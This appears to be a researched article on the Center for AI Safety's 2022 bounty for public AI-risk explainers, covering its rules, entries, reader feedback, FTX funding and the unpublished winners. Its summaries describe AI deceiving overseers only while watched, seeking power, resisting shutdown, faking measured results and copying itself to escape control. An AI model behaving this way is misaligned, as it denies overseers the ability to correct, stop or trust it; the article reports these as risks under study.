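# The Center for AI Safety's 2022 bounties for public explanations of AI risk

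## What the bounty asked for

On 4 August 2022 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, offered to pay for explanations of the risks of artificial intelligence that a newcomer could follow. It offered up to ten awards of $2,000 each, $20,000 in total, and took entries until 31 December 2022. Thomas Woodside, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang wrote the announcement, *$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials* (2022), and posted it on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong developed around discussion of human reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Most readers of both forums already take an interest in AI risk, so the organisers were largely asking people familiar with the subject to explain it to newcomers.

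CAIS describes itself on its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, as a research and field-building organisation, with Hendrycks as its director. "Field-building" means drawing more people into a line of research and training them. Zhang, who posts as Oliver Z, wrote in a hiring notice that CAIS wanted most machine-learning researchers to know the arguments about AI risk, and a significant share of them to work on safety.

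The bounty mainly concerned existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who worry about this risk think developers may one day build systems more capable than any human. If such a system's goals differed from human goals, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Others worry more about what governments, companies or criminals would do with a system that worked as intended. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) acknowledged that opinions varied widely and that many people thought the probability low, with some single-digit percentage estimates for the next century. They argued that even a small chance of a permanent loss deserved serious work.

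### Why the organisers wanted public explainers

The Center for AI Safety began its case for the bounty by claiming that very few of the technologists, machine-learning researchers and policymakers who thought about AI were thinking seriously about existential safety. The organisers expected this to lead to less good research in the short term and difficulty later in getting developers to adopt the resulting safety methods.

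The organisers then pointed to a shortage of introductory reading. Someone with no background might have to read whole books, or very long sequences of forum posts, to learn why anyone was worried. A few strong short introductions existed, but some were out of date and they did not suit every audience. They argued that more public material could help shift the "Overton window", the range of positions people can voice in public without seeming extreme.

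As a precedent they quoted Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. Legg recalled that ten or twelve years earlier people in the field would roll their eyes at the idea and walk away, and that fewer did so every year. The organisers hoped for the same change in attitudes to safety. (Legg later signed a public statement on extinction risk that CAIS wrote, along with more than 700 others.)

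Some of these steps have more support than others. The organisers cited no survey for the first. In a separate forum exchange, a reader had cited a 2016 survey against a sentence about how researchers regard safety work. Woodside, who posts as ThomasW, replied that the sentence rested mainly on Hendrycks's years of experience in the field. He added that surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area, and that over 60% of respondents in the same survey had rated a safety problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a low present concern. The claim about attention was therefore an informed impression with some survey evidence behind it.

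The claim that introductions were scarce and dated looks sounder, since the organisers' own examples of good work included a summary from 2014 and a magazine article from 2018. The step about the Overton window is the weakest. The organisers said that discussion of AGI became respectable because AI systems improved and because large laboratories ran public relations efforts. An explainer can provide something like that publicity, but it cannot improve AI systems, although the organisers also expected surprising progress to make people readier to talk about safety.

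### The brief

The organisers defined "publicly understandable" as understandable to somebody who had never read a book or technical paper on AI safety and had never read LessWrong or the EA Forum. Authors could assume that readers knew deep learning (the technique behind most modern AI) and its mathematics, but very little else. A piece could therefore be full of equations if a machine-learning engineer new to the safety debate could follow it, but it could not rely on forum jargon, even if it was otherwise in plain English.

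An "explainer" had to digest existing research and ideas from several sources into one coherent account. The organisers ruled out original research. They wanted explainers to cover more ground, at a higher level, than entries to the Distillation Contest, a separate competition for clearer versions of particular posts, papers and research agendas. In a comment on the Center for AI Safety's LessWrong post, a reader advised entrants to make bullet-point summaries of the seven model works the organisers had listed. Woodside doubted that this was a good idea, because CAIS did not just want rephrasings of single pieces of earlier work. The reader conceded that a collection of details could miss the framing needed to persuade a sceptic, and recommended testing drafts on readers.

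The model works show how loosely the organisers understood the form. Among those that the Center for AI Safety listed were a forum post, a video channel and a piece of journalism:

- *AI risk, new executive summary* (2014) makes its case in six bullet points and about a thousand words of prose. It compares the gap between humans and a future AI with the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and then imagines a spam filter that becomes powerful enough to stop spam by killing the spammers.
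- Robert Miles's YouTube channel, which Miles started in 2017, explains AI safety on video.
- Piper (2018), in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, took readers of the news site Vox through the subject in nine questions. The organisers dated the article 2020, the year in which the EA Handbook (2020) reposted it.

CAIS said that its example works did not always agree with one another and that it did not expect to agree with every claim in a winning entry, but it would not pay for work it believed was false or misleading. Authors could therefore weigh the risks differently from the organisers, though CAIS alone decided whether a claim was a reasonable disagreement or an error.

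Entrants could write an executive summary of the overall case for AI safety, or take one area, summarise the existing work on it and discuss how much it mattered. For the second kind of piece the organisers suggested eight topics. They match, almost one for one, the eight "speculative hazards" that Hendrycks and Mazeika had set out two months earlier:

- Deception and deceptive alignment: an AI system misleads people because doing so helps it reach its goals, and behaves well only while someone is checking. Hendrycks and Mazeika's comparison is with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only under test.
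- Power-seeking behaviour: more power makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a system may try to gain power whatever its final goal is.
- Emergent goals, intrasystem goals and mesa-optimization: a system ends up with objectives that nobody chose. New goals may appear as it grows more capable, or it may split a large task into subgoals that then take over, much as a department can come to serve itself at its company's expense. In mesa-optimization, training produces a system that is itself pursuing some objective, possibly a different one from the objective its developers trained it on.
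- Weaponization: people use AI for warfare, cyberattacks or the design of chemical weapons. Thieves could spread such a system by copying files.
- The "enfeeblement problem": people hand so much work and so many decisions to machines that they lose the skill, and the incentive, to run their own affairs. The film *WALL-E* shows a version of this.
- Eroded epistemics: persuasive AI and disinformation fitted to each reader wear down a society's ability to agree on facts and make decisions.
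- Proxy misspecification: developers give a system a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as viewing time in place of wellbeing, and the system maximises the stand-in at the cost of the real thing.
- Value lock-in: a small group uses powerful AI to fix its own values in place, for instance through surveillance and censorship, and later generations cannot undo it.

Four of the eight risks (weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in) could come about through human choices alone. The 2014 summary deals almost entirely with machines turning on their makers, so an entrant who worked from the topic list had more to write about than one who imitated the summary. A third, open category accepted any other explainer that offered a valuable perspective on large-scale risk from AI. One commenter on the EA Forum considered using it for the orthogonality thesis, the claim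 that a system can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any goal. The commenter thought popular introductions tend to treat this thesis too briefly.

The organisers set no length requirement, but they expected most winning entries to take less than 30 minutes to read, watch or listen to, or about 7,000 words at 240 words a minute. Piper's article, one of the model works, was longer; the EA Forum labels its repost a 43-minute read.

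CAIS accepted academic papers, blog posts, videos, podcasts, visual art and infographics, as long as they first appeared after 4 August 2022. People posting on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the Alignment Forum (a related site for technical safety research) could enter by tagging a post "AI Safety Public Materials". Everyone else sent a link through a form. LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials* page defines the tag more broadly, as a label for posts that convey AI risk to people outside the alignment community, and lists some posts from before the bounty opened and some from long after it closed.

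People could also submit older public material by somebody else, if the organisers did not already know of it. Anyone who referred a winning piece would receive a "nominal" prize, but CAIS did not say how large it would be.

Winners had to grant CAIS a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to reprint their work under their names, with or without a link to the original. They kept their copyright and could publish elsewhere. Entrants had to be over 18, and CAIS barred its own employees and current contractors from winning.

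### Audience, venue and pay

Readers of the EA Forum post soon asked about matters the brief had left open. One asked who the audience was and where the work would appear, since a Vox explainer, a report for the Brookings Institution (a Washington think tank), a published paper and a PDF attached to an email all call for different writing. Another asked about explainers for economists or doctors. The organisers told the first reader that the best pieces would generally suit either intelligent people who knew nothing of machine learning or machine-learning researchers. They also saw room for work aimed at narrower groups, but thought general pieces could inspire it later.

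The Center for AI Safety did not expect entries to have a publisher when they were submitted. It might help authors place certain pieces, put them on its own website or publish adapted versions, but it guaranteed none of this. Another commenter concluded that authors would have to publish and publicise their work themselves. The prize paid for a good text whether or not anyone outside the forums read it, which was a real gap in the plan. The organisers wanted to change what technologists and policymakers were willing to discuss, and the explainers had to reach those people to do that.

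Some readers were also unsure how the money would be divided. One asked whether every qualifying entry would receive $20,000 or a single winner would take it all. In fact, up to ten winners would get $2,000 each, and the organisers changed the post's title to make this clearer. To win, an entry had to satisfy the rules and meet a high bar, which the organisers described roughly as material that CAIS would want to use for outreach.

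The sharpest objection concerned the size of the prize. A commenter suspected that a few outstanding pieces would have most of the effect, and that the bounty should therefore encourage those. The commenter estimated that such a piece could take more than 100 hours. At 100 hours, $2,000 comes to $20 an hour before tax, assuming the author is certain to win. If an author instead spends 40 hours on an entry with, say, a one-in-four chance of winning, the expected prize is $500, or $12.50 an hour.

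If the author in the illustration spent 100 hours instead of 40, the chance of winning would have to rise from 25% to 62.5% to keep the expected rate at $12.50 an hour. Because the award was flat, a piece much better than it needed to be earned nothing extra, so an author who cared only about money would do best to write something good enough and stop. This matters less for people who meant to write an explainer anyway, or who cared more about the cause or their reputation than the fee, and a call posted on these two forums probably reached many such people. It matters most for skilled professional writers with no prior interest in AI risk, who could find steadier pay elsewhere.

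## What entrants wrote

At least five writers said in their posts that they were entering the bounty: Thane Ruthenis, Sean Osier, Leon Lang, L Rudolf L (with a co-author) and an author whom one of the organisers calls Andrew. All five submitted essays and posted them on LessWrong, the EA Forum or both. Several other people used the contest's tag without saying whether they meant to compete.

Most comments on these essays came from readers who already knew the subject. These readers were good at spotting a missing step in an argument but could rarely say how a newcomer would react to the argument.

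### *AI Risk Intro 1*

L Rudolf L and a co-author posted *AI Risk Intro 1: Advanced AI Might Be Very Bad* on 11 September 2022. LessWrong labels it a 30-minute read, at the upper end of the length the organisers expected from most winners.

The authors assume no prior knowledge and begin with what computers can and cannot do. They explain that in classical programming, a programmer has to break a task such as winning at chess into small mechanical steps. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov this way. The method failed on tasks people find easy, such as telling a cat from a dog, because nobody could write out the steps.

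In machine learning the programmer instead specifies how the system learns from data. The authors describe training as a loop:

1. Write down a very large equation with unknown constants, called parameters.
2. Fill in the parameters at random.
3. Let the system try the task, which it will do badly.
4. Use an algorithm called gradient descent to find out which way to shift each parameter so that the system does slightly better.
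5. Shift them all a little and return to step 3, until the system stops improving or the computing budget runs out.

After training, the developers know that the system does well on its training examples but not what it has learned. Many different parameter settings would do equally well on those examples, and some could give the system a goal the developers never intended. The paper gives examples of "specification gaming", where a system meets the letter of its objective in a way nobody wanted. It argues that if current trends continue, such systems will overtake people in more and more fields while developers still cannot make sure that they learn the right goals.

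The rest of the essay argues that developers may well build AGI, that its goals may not match ours, and that the mismatch is likely to end in catastrophe. To support the first claim, it cites the stated missions of OpenAI and DeepMind and a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated a 50% chance of human-level machines within 37 years. The same researchers gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, and the authors ask how many other professions would say that of their own work.

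On goals, they answer the common objection that a system clever enough to cause a catastrophe would know that people did not want one. Their reply, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that the system might know this and still not care, just as people understand that evolution selected them for having children but do not drop their other values as a result. They add "instrumental convergence", a broader form of the power-seeking argument, which holds that almost any final goal also gives a system reason to stay switched on and to protect that goal from being changed.

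They also ask why an AI system should have goals at all, given that Google Maps is useful without any. Their answer, taken from the writer Gwern, is that companies will build systems that act on their own because these will outcompete systems that only advise. They then concede that nobody knows what future systems will look like, and they mention Eric Drexler's alternative, in which many separate AI services work together. The concession matters because the argument about self-preservation applies much more clearly to a system that pursues goals than to a tool like Google Maps.

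#### Readers' objections

The essay originally opened by calling AI the most likely cause of civilisation's destruction this century, a claim it described as bold on a planet with climate change, over ten thousand nuclear weapons and Vladimir Putin. A LessWrong reader objected that anyone who worked on geopolitics would find the line naive and that officials are wary of anything resembling propaganda. The reader later clarified that mentioning Putin worked very well with most people, but that such talk could damage a career in Washington. The reader recalled using the phrase "Big Data" there, after which people stopped talking to them.

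One of the authors replied that the line was mild humour, meant to show that they knew about other serious risks, and that they had tried the opening on several people beforehand. They said they still did not understand exactly what had gone wrong, but they removed the line and every comparison to other threats. The new version only calls the conclusion "perhaps a surprising" one. Another commenter thought the concern was misplaced because people with power have no time for existential risk, so the real readers would be advisers and junior engineers.

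The objection rests on one person's experience, but the organisers' brief was to reach both technologists and policymakers, and a joke that relaxes one group may put off the other.

Another reader found the piece "both too technical and not technical enough" for general use and thought it took far too long to reach its argument, but had no remedy to suggest. Someone else thought it would suit the median college student if the longer explanations were collapsed by default. A third commenter said the essay had to be long because present-day software is so bad that people struggle to imagine the opposite problem. The complaint about order seems fair, because a newcomer has to get through chess, images of cats and gradient descent before learning why anyone is worried. The machine-learning primer is marked as skippable, but only for people who already understand machine learning.

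The authors defined an aligned system as one that tries to do what its human operators want. This led one reader to conclude that the danger from human misuse was higher than they had previously thought, since people could simply tell an obedient system to destroy something.

A sequel, *AI Risk Intro 2: Solving The Problem*, followed later that month. It takes another 27 minutes to read and drew no comments on either forum.

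### Andrew's four scenarios

Andrew wrote *Public Explainer on AI as an Existential Risk* for intelligent people with no technical background, so that they could picture the basic threat after about 20 minutes of reading. Andrew chose ease of reading over technical precision where the two conflicted. Andrew's stated goal was to persuade readers that the scenarios were likely enough to take seriously, without claiming that any was likely.

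The explainer uses an analogy in which ants invent human beings and tell them to make lots of food. Cautious ants might add a rule against using anteaters. The humans would probably plant a farm and water it, which would drown the colony even though they bear the ants no ill will. The rule would not help because the ants could only forbid dangers they already knew about.

Andrew then describes four ways in which things could go wrong:

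- **A sudden loss of control.** AI improves so fast that a system far more capable than people appears before anyone knows how to direct it. It needs no robots, because it can persuade or bribe people, break into computers and store copies of itself around the world.
- **A gradual loss of control.** This comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Automated factories, investors and regulators come to depend on one another until nobody understands the whole. People judge the machines by results they can measure, and the machines learn to fake the results. Any country that stops falls behind, so few do.
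- **Deliberate misuse.** A terrorist group uses a fairly narrow system to design a virus that is both highly contagious and highly lethal.
- **AI as a multiplier of other risks.** Mass unemployment causes unrest, or better image analysis reveals the position of nuclear submarines and weakens deterrence. No machine has to disobey anyone.

A commenter objected to Andrew's statement that AI pursues a goal people specify in a "reward function". They said the problem was much worse, because even if we knew a safe goal, we would have no idea how to build a system that pursued it. Developers reward a system for certain behaviour during training, but it may end up pursuing something else that happened to earn the same reward.

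The correction also applies to the ants. In the analogy, the humans faithfully carry out a badly chosen order to make food, so a reader could conclude that a more careful order would solve the problem. The analogy works well for that danger but leaves out the other half of the technical worry.

Woodside, one of the organisers, commented on the evidence in Andrew's piece. He recused himself from the decision on it because he knew Andrew. Andrew had relied on a survey of the 100 most cited living AI scientists, of whom 29 answered. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. Woodside pointed to newer surveys from 2019 and 2022. He also advised against citing a 10% risk estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, partly because the article was old and partly because something that looked like a paper would carry more authority. He thought that a sentence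 about how many respondents doubted that human-level AI would ever exist contained a typing error, but Andrew explained that it was only badly phrased.

### Three shorter entries

The other declared submissions take between five and nine minutes to read, and each author made the subject manageable in a different way.

In *AI Risk in Terms of Unstable Nuclear Software* (2022), Thane Ruthenis avoids talk of intelligence altogether and presents AI models as software products with revolutionary abilities and terrible reliability. Like ordinary programs, they have security holes, bugs and badly understood specifications, but under other names. An input crafted to fool a model is a hack, and strange behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is a bug. Unlike ordinary code, which engineers can read and patch, a trained model is billions of numbers.

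The best example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Its developers train it to remove dust, and it does so in their test rooms. In a real house, it knocks over potted plants and vacuums up the soil, because it learned to get as much dirt as possible into its bag. Retraining it with potted plants in the room would fix that fault, but the developers would not know what else they had missed. Unlike the ant analogy, this example shows that a machine can learn the wrong goal even when its developers intended the right one.

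Ruthenis then compares an AI system out of control with the Chernobyl reactor, which harmed people without any intent and whether or not they used its electricity. The comparison with software is weaker here, because buggy software usually fails by doing its job badly, while Ruthenis's escaped AI system is extremely good at getting past its protections. The vacuum cleaner could connect the two, since it pursues the wrong goal competently, but Ruthenis mostly asserts that a far more capable system would "do everything else on its own". Ruthenis also calls an arms race inevitable, which a sceptical newcomer might doubt.

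Sean Osier wanted almost the opposite tone for *AI Safety Executive Summary*, a five-minute read written as a final project for a summer reading group at Columbia University. Osier took the goal from the organisers' story about people rolling their eyes at AGI, and hoped only that readers would come to see AI safety as a reasonable thing for someone to work on, even if they didn't donate or get involved themselves.

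Osier's text presents most of the danger as a larger version of familiar problems. In one example, a company tells its AI system to maximise profit, and the system finds that an addictive product sells better than a good one. One commenter thought the text exceptionally useful for busy people who associate advanced AI with *The Terminator*, but advised Osier to connect present-day problems in AI ethics more closely with future ones, because readers might otherwise think the present problems had to be fixed first. The commenter also objected to a line saying experts agreed that a Google chatbot was not sentient, calling this a weasel word and asking for a link to an experiment.

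Leon Lang's *Distribution Shifts and The Importance of AI Safety* focuses on distribution shifts and recommends that readers know some machine learning. A distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers train a system on and the conditions it later operates in. Systems often misbehave after a shift, though people can currently usually notice the fault and correct it.

Lang argues that this will become harder once machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people. Companies and states will have to let AI act on its own or lose to competitors that do. AI will also do most research, which will change the world faster and make it less and less like the conditions the AI was trained in. Eventually people may lose the ability to steer the future.

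A commenter asked why people could not continue with trial and error, giving AI more feedback if it misbehaves. The commenter said that to rule this out, Lang needed to argue that the system would pursue the wrong goals and resist being stopped. Lang agreed on reflection. Lang had tacitly assumed in the essay that training ends when people start using a system, and had left out the argument about goals to keep the discussion focused.

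Lang had asked how accessible the text was to outsiders. The comment made a good point about the logic, but Lang's question went unanswered.

### Posts with the tag

LessWrong lists 16 posts under the tag "AI Safety Public Materials" from the announcement of the bounties to the end of 2022. They are the announcement, eight essays, three questions, a request for advice on writing an introduction for teenagers, a link to a podcast interview, a link to a Vox article and a post about a poster session. Counting every tagged post as an entry would therefore give about twice the number of essays.

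L Rudolf L, Ruthenis and Lang declared their essays as entries. A user called wilm had not planned *Capability and Agency as Cornerstones of AI risk* as an entry but invited the organisers to consider it. No declaration is known for the other four essays: two by Karl von Wendt, one by Eleni Angelou and the sequel to *AI Risk Intro 1*.

The essay by wilm is unusual because its author was a relative newcomer. After taking a course on AI safety, wilm was still unsure how much of the concern came from groupthink, and tried to rebuild the argument without relying on anyone's authority. Wilm concluded that a system becomes dangerous when it combines great ability with agency, meaning that it plans and acts towards goals, but admitted having no convincing example of a valuable job that would require such a system. Running a company seemed too costly to learn by trial and error, and choosing videos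 for viewers seemed too narrow. A careful beginner might get stuck at this gap, which a polished introduction would probably have hidden.

Von Wendt wrote for scientists in other fields, politicians and other decision-makers, particularly in Germany and the European Union. *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* starts from the claim that an AI system could escape human control by being better than people at the skills that decide a conflict, such as planning and manipulation, even if it did not match them at everything. Von Wendt compares such a system to fossil-fuel companies, which pursue profit, treat environmental damage as a cost and lobby against governments that try to correct them.

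Angelou's *It's (not) how you use it* (2022) is a two-minute argument against the saying that technology is only as good or bad as its use. Angelou thinks the important choices come earlier, when people design a product. She borrows Stuart Russell's comparison to a space agency, which should work out how its crew will survive on another planet before sending them there. The point is easy to follow, but she frames it with references to Marxist histories of technology and to effective altruism, which suggests an intended audience closer to the forum's readers than to the audience in the brief.

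Entries on the EA Forum are harder to identify. The contest tag's URL there now opens *AI safety resources and materials*, a wider topic that also covers course syllabi. The topic's list includes Osier's summary but not Andrew's explainer, so it omits at least one declared entry.

It does include pieces that could have been entries. Madhav Malhotra's *AI Safety For Dummies (Like Me)*, posted in August 2022, uses emoji, diagrams and a rule of thumb from safety engineering:

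Risk = probability × severity × vulnerability × exposure

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk. Malhotra assigns a branch of safety work to each. For example, making a self-driving car cope with a vandalised stop sign reduces vulnerability, and detecting faults early reduces exposure. Much of the piece concerns the organisations around a machine. Malhotra's example is the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, where managers had cut the safety budget and staff had switched off alarms. One reader downvoted the post for technical errors but welcomed more writing at that level. Malhotra replied that the aim had been simplicity and offered to correct any errors the reader named.

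*Power-seeking AI and existential risk* (2022) shows why a tag is weak evidence of eligibility, because it summarizes one report and so fitted the Distillation Contest better than the bounty. It began as a course project, and the report it condenses is by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith broke an AI catastrophe into a series of necessary steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them to reach about 5% by 2070, a figure he later raised to more than 10%.

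### Choice of subjects

Few of these writers took up the eight topics the organisers had suggested. Most made a general case for concern that relied heavily on power-seeking and badly specified goals. None of the eight tagged essays on LessWrong is mainly about weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics or value lock-in.

Andrew came closest to covering the list. Andrew's four scenarios touch on seven of the eight topics, from machines that lie to their operators to a society that can no longer change its values. They largely miss emergent goals and mesa-optimization, which the commenter on reward functions raised. Entrants may have preferred the general case because the organisers listed it first, or because a complete introduction seemed more useful than an explanation of one topic. The bounty produced several new explanations of why anyone should worry about AI, but much less on the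 particular risks that the organisers also wanted explained.

LessWrong voters only mildly favoured the general introductions. *AI Risk Intro 1* received 46 points, Ruthenis's entry 30 and Lang's 17, while the prize announcement received 71. These voters did not need the explanations, so their votes are poor evidence of how well the entries would work on others.

### The tag after 2022

LessWrong had 107 posts under the tag by November 2025, more than 80 of them posted after the deadline. Over 30 appeared between March and June 2023, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4, when AI was often in the news. People used the tag for cartoons, podcasts, a short story, a collection of memes and the first issues of CAIS's own newsletter. The most popular later post, about an argument that *New York Times* readers had liked, received 212 points.

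The wider topic on the EA Forum was still receiving posts in September 2026, including a question about where to send newcomers.

None of the known declared submissions is a video, podcast or piece of visual art. Entries sent through the Center for AI Safety's form would not appear on either forum, so the essays may be a small part of what the judges received.

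## Judging, funding and the search for winners

CAIS alone decided which entries deserved money. In late 2022 one of the organisers wrote that CAIS had been awarding prizes and would report the results in January. A search of the forum pages most likely to contain that report found no list of winners and no confirmed winner.

### How the judging worked

In the announcement, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) left the judging to its own discretion. It did not name the judges or publish a scoring scheme. The organisers came closest to setting a standard when they said they wanted material that CAIS would use for outreach.

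That standard measures how useful a piece is to CAIS, which can differ from how good it is. A fine explainer for doctors might fail if CAIS had no plans to approach doctors. CAIS had already used prize-winning material in this way. The Shane Legg quotation in the announcement came from a winning entry in CAIS's earlier arguments competition, which sought one-liners and single paragraphs on why AI safety matters.

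The judges worked on a rolling basis, so they could make an award at any time instead of comparing all the entries after the deadline. Ten awards spread evenly over the contest's 150 days would come to one every 15 days. Early entrants could get their money sooner, but the judges had to decide on each early piece without knowing what would arrive later. They risked having nothing left for a better essay in December if they were generous in September, or ending the year with money unspent if they were too strict.

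If the funds ran out early, the organisers planned to edit the announcement and notify everyone who had filled in an "interest form", a sign-up sheet for people thinking of writing something. CAIS also offered to use the form to put people with similar projects in touch. Neither the LessWrong copy of the announcement nor the EA Forum copy has a notice that the money ran out. This is a weak hint that CAIS had not made all ten awards before the deadline, though the organisers may have forgotten to add a notice.

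CAIS told winners privately, by email if they had used the submission form and by direct message if they had posted on a forum. The terms did not provide for notifying losing entrants. Because judging was rolling, an entrant who had heard nothing by November could not tell whether the judges had rejected the piece or not yet read it.

Winners had to pay their own taxes and make sure they could legally accept the prize where they lived. CAIS could check whether it was legal to send the money abroad. Entrants had to confirm that the work was original and that they owned the copyright, which people referring someone else's work could hardly do. The organisers did not explain how the terms applied to referrals.

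The only judging decision with a known public record is Woodside's recusal from judging Andrew's explainer. The written rules excluded organisers from winning but did not mention their friends, so Woodside went further than the rules required. This was a sensible precaution because the contest was advertised mainly on two forums where many regular users know one another.

Woodside's recusal also implies that the organisers took part in the judging. He did not say who would decide in his place, and it is not known whether Andrew won.

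### Who paid

The bounty's first funding came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the organisers thanked the "regranting program" of the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's grant-making arm. Regranting means giving people outside the fund a budget and letting them choose which projects to support.

The EA Forum copy has no such thanks, and its terms differ. The LessWrong terms bar employees and current contractors of FTX from winning, and entrants agree that FTX will not be liable to them for damages. The EA Forum terms name CAIS instead of FTX in both clauses. Read literally, the LessWrong version would have let a CAIS employee enter if they had not helped organise the contest.

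The organisers probably revised the EA Forum copy after FTX failed and did not change the other two. This is a guess, because neither version of the terms includes a dated note of any change.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023, relaying Reuters). The same day, the Future Fund's team announced that they had resigned and that the fund was unlikely to honour its grant commitments.

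Contests that relied on this money were in trouble. The Future Fund had been running its own contest, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that bore on its assumptions about the future of AI. Nick Beckstead, who had just left the fund, added a personal note to the announcement saying it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would receive those prizes.

When a reader on LessWrong asked about the explainer bounty, Oliver Zhang (username ozhang) replied that it was still going and that "a different source", which he did not name, now funded it. He added that CAIS had been awarding prizes throughout and would post the results in January. He gave the same answer on the EA Forum but did not mention funding.

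Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that was already supporting work on AI risk, may have funded the bounty. According to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* grant page, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 for CAIS in February 2023. Most of the description concerns a fellowship for philosophers, but the grant also supported a workshop and prizes for safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, a major machine-learning meeting. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for some CAIS prizes from about the same time as the bounty. But the explainer bounty was not a NeurIPS competition, and the grant description does not mention it. The $20,000 could also have come from CAIS's general budget or another donor.

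#### The competition that lost its funding

Zhang, who posts on the EA Forum as Oliver Z, also wrote that "the competition was no longer funded" because of the FTX collapse. On his profile there, this sentence appears a few lines above his promise of January results, without the name of the competition, so anyone reading only the profile could easily conclude that CAIS had cancelled the explainer bounty.

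He was talking about a different contest, the Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, which asked researchers for new ways to measure the safety of machine-learning systems. It was due to take submissions until August 2023. In the comments on the post, a reader who had found the website down asked whether the contest was still open. Somebody replied that CAIS had cancelled it, probably for lack of funds, and Zhang confirmed this.

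The same FTX regranting program had supported both contests, but the one for benchmark ideas was five to 25 times the size of the explainer bounty. CAIS had promised at least $100,000 for it, and up to $500,000 if the submissions were good enough. The explainer bounty would have been much cheaper for a new donor to fund, particularly if CAIS had already paid some of the prizes. Zhang did not give this as the reason, but it fits what happened.

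#### FTX's later inquiries

FTX's new managers later sought a subpoena for information about the exchange's payments to CAIS and any contracts. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that FTX gave CAIS at least $6.5 million in 2022, based on a court motion filed on 25 October 2023. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported that CAIS received the money between May and September.

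The bounty opened during those months, and its full $20,000 would be about 0.3% of the total, but nothing shows that these transfers funded it. It is also unclear whether CAIS paid any early winners with FTX money before the collapse or paid everyone from the replacement source.

### The search for the January results

Zhang's comment is the best evidence that anyone won, because he was an organiser of the contest. He wrote of "prizes" in the plural, which taken literally means at least two awards, or $4,000 at the advertised rate. The total could be lower if he was counting the nominal prizes for referrals, and it could be as high as $20,000.

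A LessWrong commenter later asked whether the results were out and, if not, whether CAIS still meant to post them. The commenter was following up on a question from "Leon", who may be the entrant Leon Lang. No answer appears below the comment in the CAIS thread.

The search for results covered these places:

- **The announcement on three forums.** The comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum include Zhang's promise but no results, and the text of the Alignment Forum copy has none either.
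- **Zhang's own posts.** After announcing the bounty, ozhang put six more posts on LessWrong: one about a course, four issues of a CAIS newsletter and one announcing a new contest. None is a results post. His Oliver Z profile on the EA Forum also shows posts about courses and the newsletter, but no results.
- **The contest's tag.** None of the posts that LessWrong lists under "AI Safety Public Materials" announces winners.
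- **A log of finished contests.** The entries in EA Forum's *Bounty (closed)* include the announcement of the explainer bounty. They also include a post naming the winners of another contest, the AI Alignment Awards, but no equivalent for the bounty.

The second of these is the most significant because Zhang had not stopped using the forums. He was still posting on CAIS's behalf in the spring of 2023, a few months after the results were due.

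Two passages about winners in the LessWrong thread refer to the earlier arguments competition, not the bounty. In a footnote to the announcement, CAIS says that it has notified all the winners and that anyone who has not heard did not win. A commenter also links to a collection of winning arguments. CAIS released the arguments competition's results in the same post that opened the bounty, so nobody could have won the bounty by then.

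Neither Lang nor Andrew has added a note about winning to their forum posts. This is weak evidence that they lost, because people often don't update a post after its first few weeks.

The search did not cover CAIS's annual reviews and tax filings, Woodside's and Hendrycks's personal pages, or entrants' own websites and CVs, any of which might identify a winner. Entrants' CVs may be the most promising, since a student or young researcher would probably list a $2,000 writing prize. The outcome of all five declared submissions is still unknown.

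Privacy does not explain the lack of a list, because by entering, winners gave CAIS permission to use their names for any purpose related to the contest. Winners were also free to announce the news themselves. The organisers may simply have become busy with other work just as this small contest ended, so that nobody wrote the report, but there is no direct evidence for this.

### What remains unknown without a list

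The number of entries is missing, and it cannot be counted from the forums because they do not show entries sent through the submission form. Without that number and the number of winners, nobody outside CAIS can work out the acceptance rate.

That rate largely determines whether the bounty was a good offer. Suppose again that an author spends 40 hours on an entry. If CAIS received 20 entries and rewarded ten of them, the average chance was 50% and the expected pay was $25 an hour. If it received 100 and rewarded two, the chance was 2% and the expected pay was $1 an hour. Both cases are invented but compatible with Zhang's comment.

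The cost to CAIS is just as uncertain. Two explainers would have cost $4,000 in prizes and ten would have cost $20,000, or $2,000 each in both cases, before counting the time staff spent on judging. If most of the entries were poor, that time may have cost more than the prizes. If CAIS never used some of the winning pieces, it paid more than the advertised $2,000 for each useful explainer.

The judges' standard is the hardest part to reconstruct. Even the number of winners would be ambiguous, since two awards could mean that the judges were strict or that the entries were weak. The winning texts would show much more, including whether CAIS preferred complete introductions or pieces on one of its eight suggested topics, and how much technical detail it would accept. They would also show whether the judges shared forum readers' objections, such as the complaint that *AI Risk Intro 1* took too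 long to reach its argument. Later entrants can infer the standard only from the announcement, the works it gave as models and one comment about outreach.

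## What similar contests and reader tests show

Without a list of the bounty's winners, the best evidence on paying the public for explanations comes from contests that published their results, including one CAIS had run itself.

### The arguments competition

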